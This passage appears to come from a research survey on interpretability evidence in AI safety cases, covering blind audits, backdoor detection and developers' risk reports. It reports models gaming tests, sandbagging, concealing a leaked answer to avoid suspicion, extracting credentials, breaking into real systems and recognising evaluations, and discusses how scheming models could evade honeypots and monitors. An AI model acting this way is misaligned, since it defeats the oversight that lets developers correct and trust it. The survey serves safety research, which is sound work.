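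Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the agent failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is weak by late 2026 standards, so a stronger model might get more from the same tools.

AuditBench can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted fault. The agent also gets full credit if one of its ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. In a real audit, a list of ten suspected faults, at most one of them real, would not be very useful to the developer.

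*Pando* (2026) tests the idea that internal tools are most valuable when a model won't explain itself. Its models follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car, and explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting did at least as well as every internal method. When they were missing or misleading, the study singles out gradient-based attribution as useful. This method estimates how strongly small changes would affect the answer. Much of the apparent benefit of internal tools in other studies could therefore come from comparing them with poor prompting.

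The benefit of interpretability tools also depends on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) audited 163 medical models, each with a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age. Feature readings, steering and a variant of the logit lens all helped auditors find the racial bias, but steering made them worse at finding the age bias. Conversation worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. Again, every model had a fault, so the study measures detection but not false alarms on models without faults.

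### Maps and circuits remain untested

No published blind audit has used a developmental map. Ji and colleagues' November 2026 list of uses of loss geometry and susceptibility includes studies of learning stages, attention heads and a reward model, but no blind audit. None of the audits described above used a circuit either. Circuit research is poorly suited to blind audits because the auditor doesn't yet know which behaviour to explain. A map doesn't require the auditor to choose a behaviour first, so the lack of a test is more disappointing for maps than for circuits.

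The closest thing to a blind audit is a method for catching backdoors, hidden responses that a model gives only when its input contains a trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) vary a network's weights with the same kind of sampler that produces the maps, and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the losses rise and fall together, the network is probably processing the new input in the usual way; otherwise, it may be processing it unusually.

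The tests used language models with two and eight billion weights. Given a random triggered input and a random normal one, the method rates the triggered one as more suspicious at least 98% of the time. On one backdoor with a subtle trigger, three of the four rival methods, which look for unusual internal activity, did at best slightly better than chance.

This result is encouraging for measurements based on the loss, but the task differs from auditing. The researchers supplied many triggered inputs, whereas an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see one. The method judges inputs as they arrive, so it could help monitor a model in use, but it can't establish beforehand that the model has no backdoor. It also uses only the finished network, not its training history.

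A blind test of maps would have to give analysts the checkpoints of several models, some faulty and some sound. The test would need sound models because their maps can also differ from one another, as they did in how the spacing fin developed.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Planted faults may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually create them by further training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in its internal activity. A fault that arose gradually during ordinary training might be more spread out.

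Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in several ways, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic versions, they worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 11% of the time in these versions. Quirks were also harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk, where the oracles revealed them only 16% of the time. None of the other ways of planting a quirk made it consistently easier or harder to detect across the three quirks.

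The best results also depended on comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk. A developer may have no such copy if a fault arose naturally, because the fault may have no clear starting point. Saved checkpoints might partly substitute for the copy, which is a reason to try developmental methods in these audits.

Planted faults may also sometimes be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that chose to sandbag for its own purposes might have to work out when and how, and an auditor could notice this in its written reasoning. It might also have a clearer internal representation of what it was doing, which would make the sandbagging easier for probes to detect.

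A more realistic model does not always hide its fault better. Narrow training often damages a model's general abilities, and Wang, Bau and Wallace found that this damage can obscure the fault. Among 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens showed quirks more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the medical models, the racial bias was easier to read in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but the gender bias was harder to read in those that had kept more of their conversational ability.

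The best argument for planting faults is that nobody has a collection of naturally deceptive models with confirmed answers, and a detection rate can't be calculated without them. Some tools do seem to work on both planted and natural faults. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a behavioural agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into "spiritual bliss". But that tendency is conspicuous. For tools that examine a model's internals instead of its behaviour, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) still describes it as unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

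Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on faults planted in many different ways and giving little weight to the result for any single model. A reviewer who receives a detection rate should at least ask how the test models got their faults and whether the auditors had a fault-free copy for comparison.

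## Internal evidence in developers' risk reports

Developers deciding whether to release a new model have no list of planted faults to check their findings against. Since 2025, Anthropic has published risk reports that argue, much as a safety case would, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. It also publishes a system card for each major model, describing its tests and their results. Anthropic used almost no evidence from inside the model at first and now uses a good deal, though seldom as the main support for a conclusion.

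### A pilot report based on behaviour

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

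The evidence came from behavioural tests, monitoring and experience with similar earlier models. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it had not made significant use of tools for examining the model's internals. It hoped to use them in future because they might give firmer assurance that a model was not deliberately undermining its tests.

The omission probably did little harm in this case, because a model that makes obvious mistakes on tasks lasting tens of minutes is unlikely to keep up a deception through hundreds of simulated situations. This argument weakens as models become more reliable. The argument from experience also depends on each model being fairly similar to the last. Anthropic wrote that without similar predecessors, it would have wanted more internal evidence that Opus 4 was not faking its limitations.

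### Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's review

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has a separate section on internal evidence. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks examining the model, partly with the help of AI agents, in work the company called "exploratory". Anthropic thought that such an investigation would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in a wide variety of situations, but did not expect it to catch misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers had not studied.

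The investigation probably had this blind spot, which developmental maps share. The claim that it would have caught broader goals is hard to check, because Anthropic gives no detection rate for the investigation, and most of the exercises with planted faults that the company cites tested its behavioural audits.

To make the behavioural tests more trustworthy, the researchers also suppressed internal activity that could lead Opus 4.6 to believe it was being tested. They ran most of the tests their argument depended on both with and without this suppression. But Anthropic said it did not understand the model's internal states well enough to draw a definitive conclusion from them. It compared this limit to neuroscience, whose methods cannot yet rule out deception in people. It again rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

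METR, an independent evaluator, saw an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agrees with the overall rating but is "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Its main worry was that the model might recognise tests. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

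METR made no separate judgement on the interpretability work. It said it was more confident in the rating because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer cannot have this evidence before release, when a safety case is most needed.

### Features active during rule-breaking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026) contains far more internal evidence. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and used steering to test what some of its features did. They also used an "activation verbaliser", which is related to the activation oracles in AuditBench but trained differently, to describe internal activity in words. Anthropic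 calls the verbaliser non-mechanistic and warns that it can invent details.

The researchers used features to search for misconduct during training. They listed concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, found features that matched them, and flagged any transcript in which a feature was more active than in 99% of comparison transcripts. An AI model then grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. The grouping and review matter because the threshold produces many false alarms. With 50 unrelated features, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one.

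The search found real problems. A feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model looked through files for the criteria that would be used to grade its work. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active when it found a way to run commands that its tools did not allow.

A third example is harder to judge. A bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied some files instead, which was a valid solution. As it did this, a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for this might teach it to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the features revealed, but it never trained the model directly on feature readings.

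Anthropic examined some episodes more closely, using earlier versions of the model. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. A person reading its written reasoning would have caught the cover-up anyway, since the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features were more informative about the original search. No worrying feature was active then, which suggested to Anthropic that the search was an accident.

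Another episode weakens that inference. The model deleted a test file despite being told not to modify test files. On about 10% of tokens, the verbaliser described the model as thinking about how someone would grade the work, although the model never wrote this down. The autoencoder showed no feature for thinking about a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. If so, the autoencoder could also have missed a sign that the database search was deliberate.

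### What steering revealed

The researchers used steering to test whether such features affected the model's behaviour. In one case, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and sign the result. The model lacked the necessary credentials and tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at the time.

Suppressing the feature made the model search for credentials less often and try ordinary methods instead. Amplifying it also reduced these searches, because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the forbidden action and the fact that it is forbidden. Given these results, people monitoring a model cannot assume that a more active "unsafe" feature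 means a more dangerous model.

The researchers also studied destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering the model towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made these actions more common, and steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer, which few people would have predicted from the labels. The negative emotions seemed to make the model reason more before acting.

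### How often the model suspected a test

To find out whether Mythos Preview recognised its tests, the researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns. An AI grader judged whether each of the verbaliser's descriptions referred to an evaluation. In one scenario, the model played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy highly enriched uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

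The frequency depends heavily on what one counts:

| What Anthropic counted | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Turns in behavioural audits | 7.6%, with another 9.4% ambiguous |
| Separate conversations within those audits | 28.7% |
| Whole audit transcripts | More than half |
| Turns in ordinary internal coding sessions | About 0.3% |

The 7.6% includes some turns in which the model wrote down its suspicion, while the other figures cover awareness that it did not write down. The claim that Mythos Preview secretly suspected a test in 29% of transcripts matches the figure for separate conversations. The figure for whole transcripts may be inflated because some audits ended with an open discussion of testing.

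The coding sessions provided a check for false alarms, which most studies of internal evidence lack. However, they were mostly less dramatic than the audits, and Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes situations. A separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so there is little reason to trust the exact percentages.

The researchers then tried suppressing test awareness in an early version of the model. It mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

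The steering experiment was the most important internal evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the card. The company rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It cited the experiment as a reason to think that test awareness was not concealing serious misalignment, but relied mainly on observations of how the model behaved in real work inside the company. It admitted having no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal any hidden misalignment, and it had not used steering in its most realistic audits.

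The need for internal evidence was growing. Mythos Preview was a larger advance over its predecessor than earlier models had been over theirs, so Anthropic gave less weight to the argument from experience with earlier models. A technical error had also exposed the model's private reasoning to the reward signal in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

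### Neither a circuit nor a map

Almost all of this evidence consists of readings of chosen features, so it is neither a circuit nor a developmental map. The steering experiments show that some features affected the model's output, but the researchers did not trace the steps between a feature and the action or measure the faithfulness of any circuit. To explain the steering results, Anthropic hypothesizes in the card that a "guilt/refusal circuit" may override misconduct, but it does not identify the circuit's parts.

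The readings also cover too little of the network to be a map of it. They come mostly from one layer, and in the monitoring work the researchers chose most of the concepts in advance. The transcripts came from different stages of training, but comparing them tracks changes in the model's behaviour rather than the development of its components.

The closest thing to developmental evidence was a comparison of the model before and after it learned to act as an assistant. The researchers gave both versions the beginnings of transcripts that had led to misconduct. The later version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions.

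They tried to explain these changes from the model's internals and largely failed. The same feature often had different effects in the two versions, so a change in its activity did not explain a change in behaviour. Searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands worked better, and in some cases turned up examples that had directly rewarded the misconduct. This search takes far fewer resources than measuring susceptibilities. But it can find only examples that resemble the behaviour, and Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment showed that data can also change what a model learns without demonstrating it.

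### Why the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported interpretability evidence that the model internally represented reckless actions as breaking the rules even as it took them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two disclosures of incidents during model testing. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

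In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company attributing the change to recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same explanation. The change was therefore a response to observed incidents rather than to any reading of the models' internals.

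Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". The incidents were evidence about the assessments, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it concludes that the increase reflected uncertainty and not new evidence. In a later investigation, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The internal readings had indicated the right kind of problem, a model that recognises a rule and breaks it anyway, but not how far the model would go.

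### Internal evidence after the incidents

In the most serious incident that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted that the models believed this, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote. Members of the US Congress had the same concern. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not answered a question about evidence, other than transcripts, that could show whether a model had argued itself out of a correct conclusion.

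Readings of the model's internals provided little conclusive evidence. Anthropic used one tool that describes internal activity in a paragraph of text, and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a particular word. Together, they "weakly" suggested that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

Behavioural experiments gave clearer results. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after about 1% of its actions. When the researchers added signs at one point in the transcript that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model said so rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions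 outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, much as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that it had reached the public internet.

Anthropic says that it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than readings of its internals, because researchers have more experience interpreting reasoning and answers. This preference is understandable, but the Mythos 5 incident shows a weakness in it. The company found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated would have misled the monitors too.

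The investigators also looked for the source of the biased reasoning by comparing models going back to the Claude 4 series and searching transcripts from training, but they found no definitive cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs they examined, and additional alignment training reduced it. Developmental research is meant to help with questions like this, but the investigators studied the models' behaviour and did not trace any internal structure through training.

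In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with a new system card. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance projects, and no other model in the comparison scored above 21.3%. After an advance of that size, good behaviour by earlier models is weaker evidence of how the new one will behave, so a developer who wants to claim that the risk is still low needs other, stronger evidence.

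## What each kind of evidence can support in a safety case

Researchers worked out how a developer might argue for safety from a model's internals before any developer had seriously tried it. Their 2024 proposals give interpretability a large role in principle but a small one in practice. All of them require a reason to believe that a search of the model's internals would have found any danger that existed.

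### Three proposals from 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments for safety into four groups. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Interpretability could support an argument about control or one about trustworthiness, and they rate the two uses differently:

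| Use of interpretability | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability to more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: spot dangerous reasoning and stop the model | Weak to moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Trustworthiness: show that the model is not faking good behaviour | Weak to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

An argument has weak practicality if it needs research breakthroughs unlike any the field has seen, and moderate practicality if it needs steady progress of a familiar kind. Its maximum strength is strong if it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own, and moderate if it would need other arguments of similar strength to do so.

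In the control version, developers monitor the model's internal activity for signs of dangerous behavior, such as a plan involving biological weapons, and shut the model down if they find any. In the trustworthiness version, they might look for the activity that represents whether it is safe to misbehave, amplify it, and see whether the model misbehaves. Clymer and colleagues think this is slightly easier because researchers know what sort of reasoning to look for, but they doubt that developers could produce a strong version soon.

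Their main worry about both versions is that the tools may be too coarse to detect the dangerous reasoning, or that the model may reason about weapons in a roundabout way that the tools miss. They suggest testing this by training a model to evade the tools.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, deal with models that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They break the risk into three probabilities:

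P(harm from scheming) = P(model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(this causes harm, if it does)

Evidence that a model is not disposed to scheme would lower the middle term. Balesni and colleagues say such evidence can support a safety case but cannot yet be its main basis, because researchers don't agree on whether or how the argument can be made strong.

Developers can get this evidence by offering the model fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots. A model that ignores them may be well behaved, or it may be pretending. If it can plan without writing its plans down, developers would need to detect pretence with probes of its internal activity, and to check those probes on models deliberately trained to scheme.

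Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model could also pass tests by misbehaving very rarely, perhaps at one in 10,000 good opportunities. A test with 1,000 honeypots would then catch it only about 10% of the time, even if the model could not tell them from real opportunities. Internal evidence might do much better, since a model that weighs every opportunity could leave traces of doing so even when it decides not to act. This is one of the best reasons to look inside a model, though internal evidence wouldn't help in this way with a model that simply reacts to a rare cue.

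They also describe a use for probes in control. In their hypothetical example, an AI agent prepares training data for other models and might poison it. A weaker model monitoring the agent misses subtle attacks, and one as capable as the agent might collude with it, so the developers add probes that read the agent's internal activity.

Anthropic's proposal is one of three hypothetical arguments in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. In the company's safety policy, ASL-4 is a level for models that might, for example, enable catastrophic misuse or carry out AI research on their own. In the interpretability sketch, researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar methods to find features linked to deception and harmful plans, then monitor those features while people use the model. They test the method by having one team secretly build misaligned models for another team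 to catch.

*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* quotes a strict rule from the sketch, under which the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one if the most worrying features are active more than a handful of times in real use. The rule protects against sabotage only if the model cannot commit it without activating one of the monitored features. It is practical only if harmless conversations almost never activate those features.

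Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find such features. Sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that are active in their training examples, and these features should almost never be active in ordinary use. Researchers could add unusual examples, such as transcripts of harmful behaviour, but would then have to show that the features work the same way when a model really misbehaves. In reply, the sketch's author agrees that this is an open problem and says a similar argument could use circuits or a combination of features. For instance, monitoring might raise an alarm only if the model represents an intention to carry out a harmful plan and does not attribute it to a fictional character.

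Anthropic's document concludes that none of its three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic has since run something close to the trustworthiness experiment that Clymer and colleagues described, by suppressing its models' awareness of being tested. Clymer and colleagues also proposed testbeds, in which developers must distinguish a model that misbehaves on a few inputs from one that doesn't, using only inputs on which the two behave alike. The published blind audits are a looser version of this, because the auditors could try any input they liked.

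Developers have also begun to write real risk reports. As late as 2025, Anthropic had published only sketches of the arguments it might use and had never prepared a complete case about misalignment. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's attempt at something close to one, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The traditional plan was to argue separately from capability, alignment and control, but this proved inadequate for current models, which can already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitors them.

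The safety case for a model that could do harm has to rely more on alignment and control. Internal evidence would help there, but how much it can support depends on exactly what the developer claims.

### Claim 1: a known mechanism works as described

Suppose a developer's safety case relies on the claim that certain components of a model detect requests for help building weapons and cause the model to refuse. A circuit is the right kind of evidence for this claim, especially if it has correctly predicted the results of interventions and the model's answers to new requests. Because different analysts often find different circuits, the developer should claim only the parts and steps that recur across analyses.

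Even then, the account may not be final. Barez and colleagues give the example of small, very simple networks trained on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as the rotations of a shape. One team explained how the networks performed these operations. Another argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. A safety case can still hold after such a revision if it depends on predictions that the old account got right, but not if it depends on the old account being complete.

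A map cannot support the claim on its own, but analysts can use it to decide where to test the claim. For example, if the refusal components respond unexpectedly to medical questions or to requests in another language, the analysts should test those inputs next. Maps from later checkpoints could also show that further training has altered the components, in which case the old circuit results may no longer apply. A map and a circuit together would therefore support a claim about a wider range of inputs than a circuit alone.

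A refusal circuit that works perfectly whenever it is active does little good if attackers can avoid activating it. Barez and colleagues warn that publishing such a circuit could help attackers bypass it, so developers may have good reason to show it only to reviewers.

### Claim 2: the model contains no dangerous mechanism

Circuits are poor evidence for this claim, because a circuit search can at most rule out a particular mechanism on particular prompts. Removing a known mechanism is not much more reassuring. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical report that a deception circuit has been completely removed, when in fact a backup pathway has taken its place.

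They also describe a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no deception circuit. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. Using feature labels to choose where to look doesn't solve the problem, because a feature with a harmless label can still contribute to deception. If the team searched a replacement model, the result may not apply to the original.

One recommendation is to state the limits of the search in the claim itself. A team might report that it found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each one affects the output. This claim is honest and easy to check, but a reviewer still needs to know how often that kind of search misses a deception circuit.

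A map improves coverage, but it works best for mechanisms that are active on common inputs, such as a general tendency to flatter. Rare triggers are much harder. Suppose a dangerous mechanism responds to a phrase that occurs on average once in ten million tokens, and researchers build a map from two million. They should expect 0.2 occurrences, so the chance of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

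This assumes that the researchers sample tokens independently and at random from text where the phrase occurs at that rate. If the phrase tends to appear several times in the same document, the chance is lower.

A sample would need about 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. It would need about 600 million to include an expected 60 examples, as many as in one of the smaller clusters that Gordon and colleagues found. A service that processes a billion tokens of similar text a day would encounter the phrase about a hundred times daily. The phrase's rarity in ordinary text would not protect against an attacker who knew it, because they could use it at any time.

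Using both methods can support the claim that a search good at finding dangerous mechanisms found none, though this still does not prove that none exist. The claim needs quantitative evidence that the search was reliable. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, made the general point in 2024 that a failed search is trustworthy evidence only if there is a positive argument for its reliability.

Suppose 5% of models like this one have a serious fault, and a test wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Here is what would happen to 10,000 such models if the test caught 60% of the faults, and if it caught 95%:

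| | Test catches 60% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models | 500 | 500 |
| Faulty models that pass | 200 | 25 |
| Sound models that pass | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Chance that a model that passes is faulty | 2.2% | 0.3% |

The weaker test cuts the risk by a little more than half, and the stronger one cuts it to about one-eighteenth. If a developer reports a clean result without a detection rate, reviewers can't tell which reduction applies.

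The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The starting figure of 5% is right. If it were 20%, a clean result would leave 9.5% with the weaker test and 1.3% with the stronger one.
- The test catches real faults as often as it caught the faults used to measure it.
- It raises false alarms on this model as often as on the sound models used to measure it.
- The developer did not keep adjusting the test or the model until the result was clean.

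Establishing the detection rate also takes many planted faults. If a test caught all 59 planted faults, reviewers could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of faults of that kind. Audits with two or three faulty models are too small to support a similar claim.

Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If every fault led to catastrophe, the risk would exceed that even with the stronger test. If other safeguards independently stopped nine out of ten faults from causing one, the risk would fall to about 0.03% with the stronger test, but only to about 0.2% with the weaker test, which is still too high.

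Combining tests helps most when they miss different faults. If a model passes two tests that each catch 60% of faults, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that it is faulty falls to 0.9%. If both tests miss the same faults, the second adds almost nothing. The benefit of combining tests that miss different faults may be the best argument for using maps and circuits alongside behavioural tests. However, a fault with a rare trigger could easily escape all three because nobody used the input that sets it off.

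### Claim 3: training has not created a new dangerous mechanism

Maps are most promising as evidence that further training did not introduce a danger. If a developer has already made a good safety case for one version of a model and then trains it further, that is all the developer now needs to show. It is easier than showing that the model has no dangerous mechanisms at all.

Balesni and colleagues outline an argument of this kind that starts from the training process. Researchers guess which properties of training might lead to scheming, then test whether those properties produce warning signs, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Ideally, they run these tests on weaker models whose scheming is easier to catch. They then train the real model without the properties that produced warning signs. The argument assumes that the researchers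 have studied most of the properties that matter, that a lack of warning signs makes scheming unlikely, and that results from one training process apply to another.

In another of Anthropic's sketches, researchers test whether training rewards deception. The model writes its reasoning on a scratchpad hidden from the reward model. The researchers compare the rewards for deceptive and honest reasoning, and check whether deception becomes more common as training goes on. Anthropic acknowledges that the scratchpad may not capture everything that happens inside the model.

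A developmental map could help with that gap. By comparing maps from before and after the extra training, analysts might find inputs that the network now processes differently even though the scratchpad has not changed. Feature readings have already had some success at this kind of task. Barez and colleagues cite research in which readings of features linked to broad misalignment sometimes gave earlier warning than behavioural tests.

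Circuits alone would contribute less. Analysts could repeat their old tests and confirm that known mechanisms still work, but they might never look at a new mechanism. With a map of the changes, they could use circuit experiments to find out what each change does.

Comparing a model's map with that of an earlier version has three serious difficulties. Maps can change for harmless reasons, so the developer would need maps from several ordinary training runs to know how much change is normal. Extra training might also create a danger by slightly strengthening a connection between mechanisms the model already had, which might barely alter the map. Finally, the comparison relies on the case that the earlier version was safe. If that version had a hidden backdoor, the two maps could match perfectly and the model would still be dangerous.

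Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of research on training. Developmental interpretability mainly tries to explain how structures form. Interpretability across time, as they call it, aims to predict a model's important properties before training ends, identify what causes bad ones, and intervene. A safety case needs results of the second kind. Most of the published maps belong to the first, though the patterning experiments come closer to the second.

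### A model argument

Suppose a developer wants to supply a coding assistant to one company, and fears that the model has a hidden mechanism for putting security holes into code. An argument that used a map to choose where to look, and circuit experiments to test what it found, might go like this:

1. The case covers this exact set of weights, used for coding at this company for six months. Any further training ends it.
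2. The team mapped every attention head and MLP before and after the last stage of training, on 30 million tokens that included the model's own coding sessions. They checked that their random changes to the weights left the model working normally.
3. Before seeing the maps, they wrote down a rule for what to investigate. They would examine every group of inputs that the network processed differently after the last stage, unless a known mechanism explained the difference.
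4. For each group, they identified the components responsible, predicted how the model would respond to new prompts, and tested the predictions by intervention. A separate team repeated the work with other methods. Every group had a harmless explanation.
5. In blind trials, the whole procedure caught 95% of models with planted sabotage mechanisms and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones.
6. The procedure would catch a naturally occurring sabotage mechanism at least as often as a planted one. **This is the weakest step.**
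7. If there was a 5% chance of such a mechanism before the search, there is now about a 0.3% chance. Monitoring and human code review deal with the risk that remains.

Nobody could make this argument today, because researchers have not mapped a frontier model and no published blind audit has used a map or a circuit. More time and money might solve those problems. Step 6 is harder, because nobody has a collection of models that learned sabotage without anyone planting it, and a capable model might hide a mechanism better than the people who plant them. If the procedure caught only 20% of natural faults, a clean result would leave a risk of 4.2%, only slightly below the original 5%.

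The developer could partly defend step 6 by planting faults in many ways and by training some models to evade the procedure, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. Otherwise it would be more honest to claim only that the model probably has no sabotage mechanism of the kinds the team planted.

Step 5 measures the whole procedure for a reason. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the map flags something suspicious in 95% of faulty models and 30% of sound ones. The circuit experiments then confirm 90% of the real faults and mistakenly confirm 10% of the false alarms. The combined procedure catches 85.5% of faulty models and flags 3% of sound ones. With a 5% starting risk, this is how the results would compare:

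| | Map alone | Map followed by circuit experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged model is faulty | 14% | 60% |
| Chance that a model that passes is faulty | 0.4% | 0.8% |

An alarm from the map is far more believable once circuit experiments confirm it, which matters if the alarm could delay a release. But the experiments can't find faults the map missed, and they sometimes rule out a real fault that the map flagged, so a clean result becomes slightly less reassuring. A developer who quoted the map's detection rate for the whole procedure would overstate how many faults it catches.

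The trials should also test the procedure without the map. If auditors do equally well by talking to the model and following up their suspicions with interventions, the map adds work without improving safety.

### Could interpretability become reliable enough?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He says he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and sets Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also worries that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to be ready in time.

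Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, researchers had found at most 3% of them. He was optimistic because progress had been fast. A year earlier, nobody had been able to identify millions of concepts in a model or trace the steps it took.

A test that caught only 60% of faults would meet Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting "most" of them, but a clean result would still leave nearly half of the original risk. Such a test would be very useful for finding problems to fix, but it could not support a claim that a model has no faults.

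Amodei compares the scan to a doctor's, which diagnoses a disease and later shows whether the treatment is working. But unlike a tumour, a model trained until its scan looks clean might learn to do the same things in a way that the scan misses. One precaution in Anthropic's sketches is never to train a model on the features that the safety case relies on.

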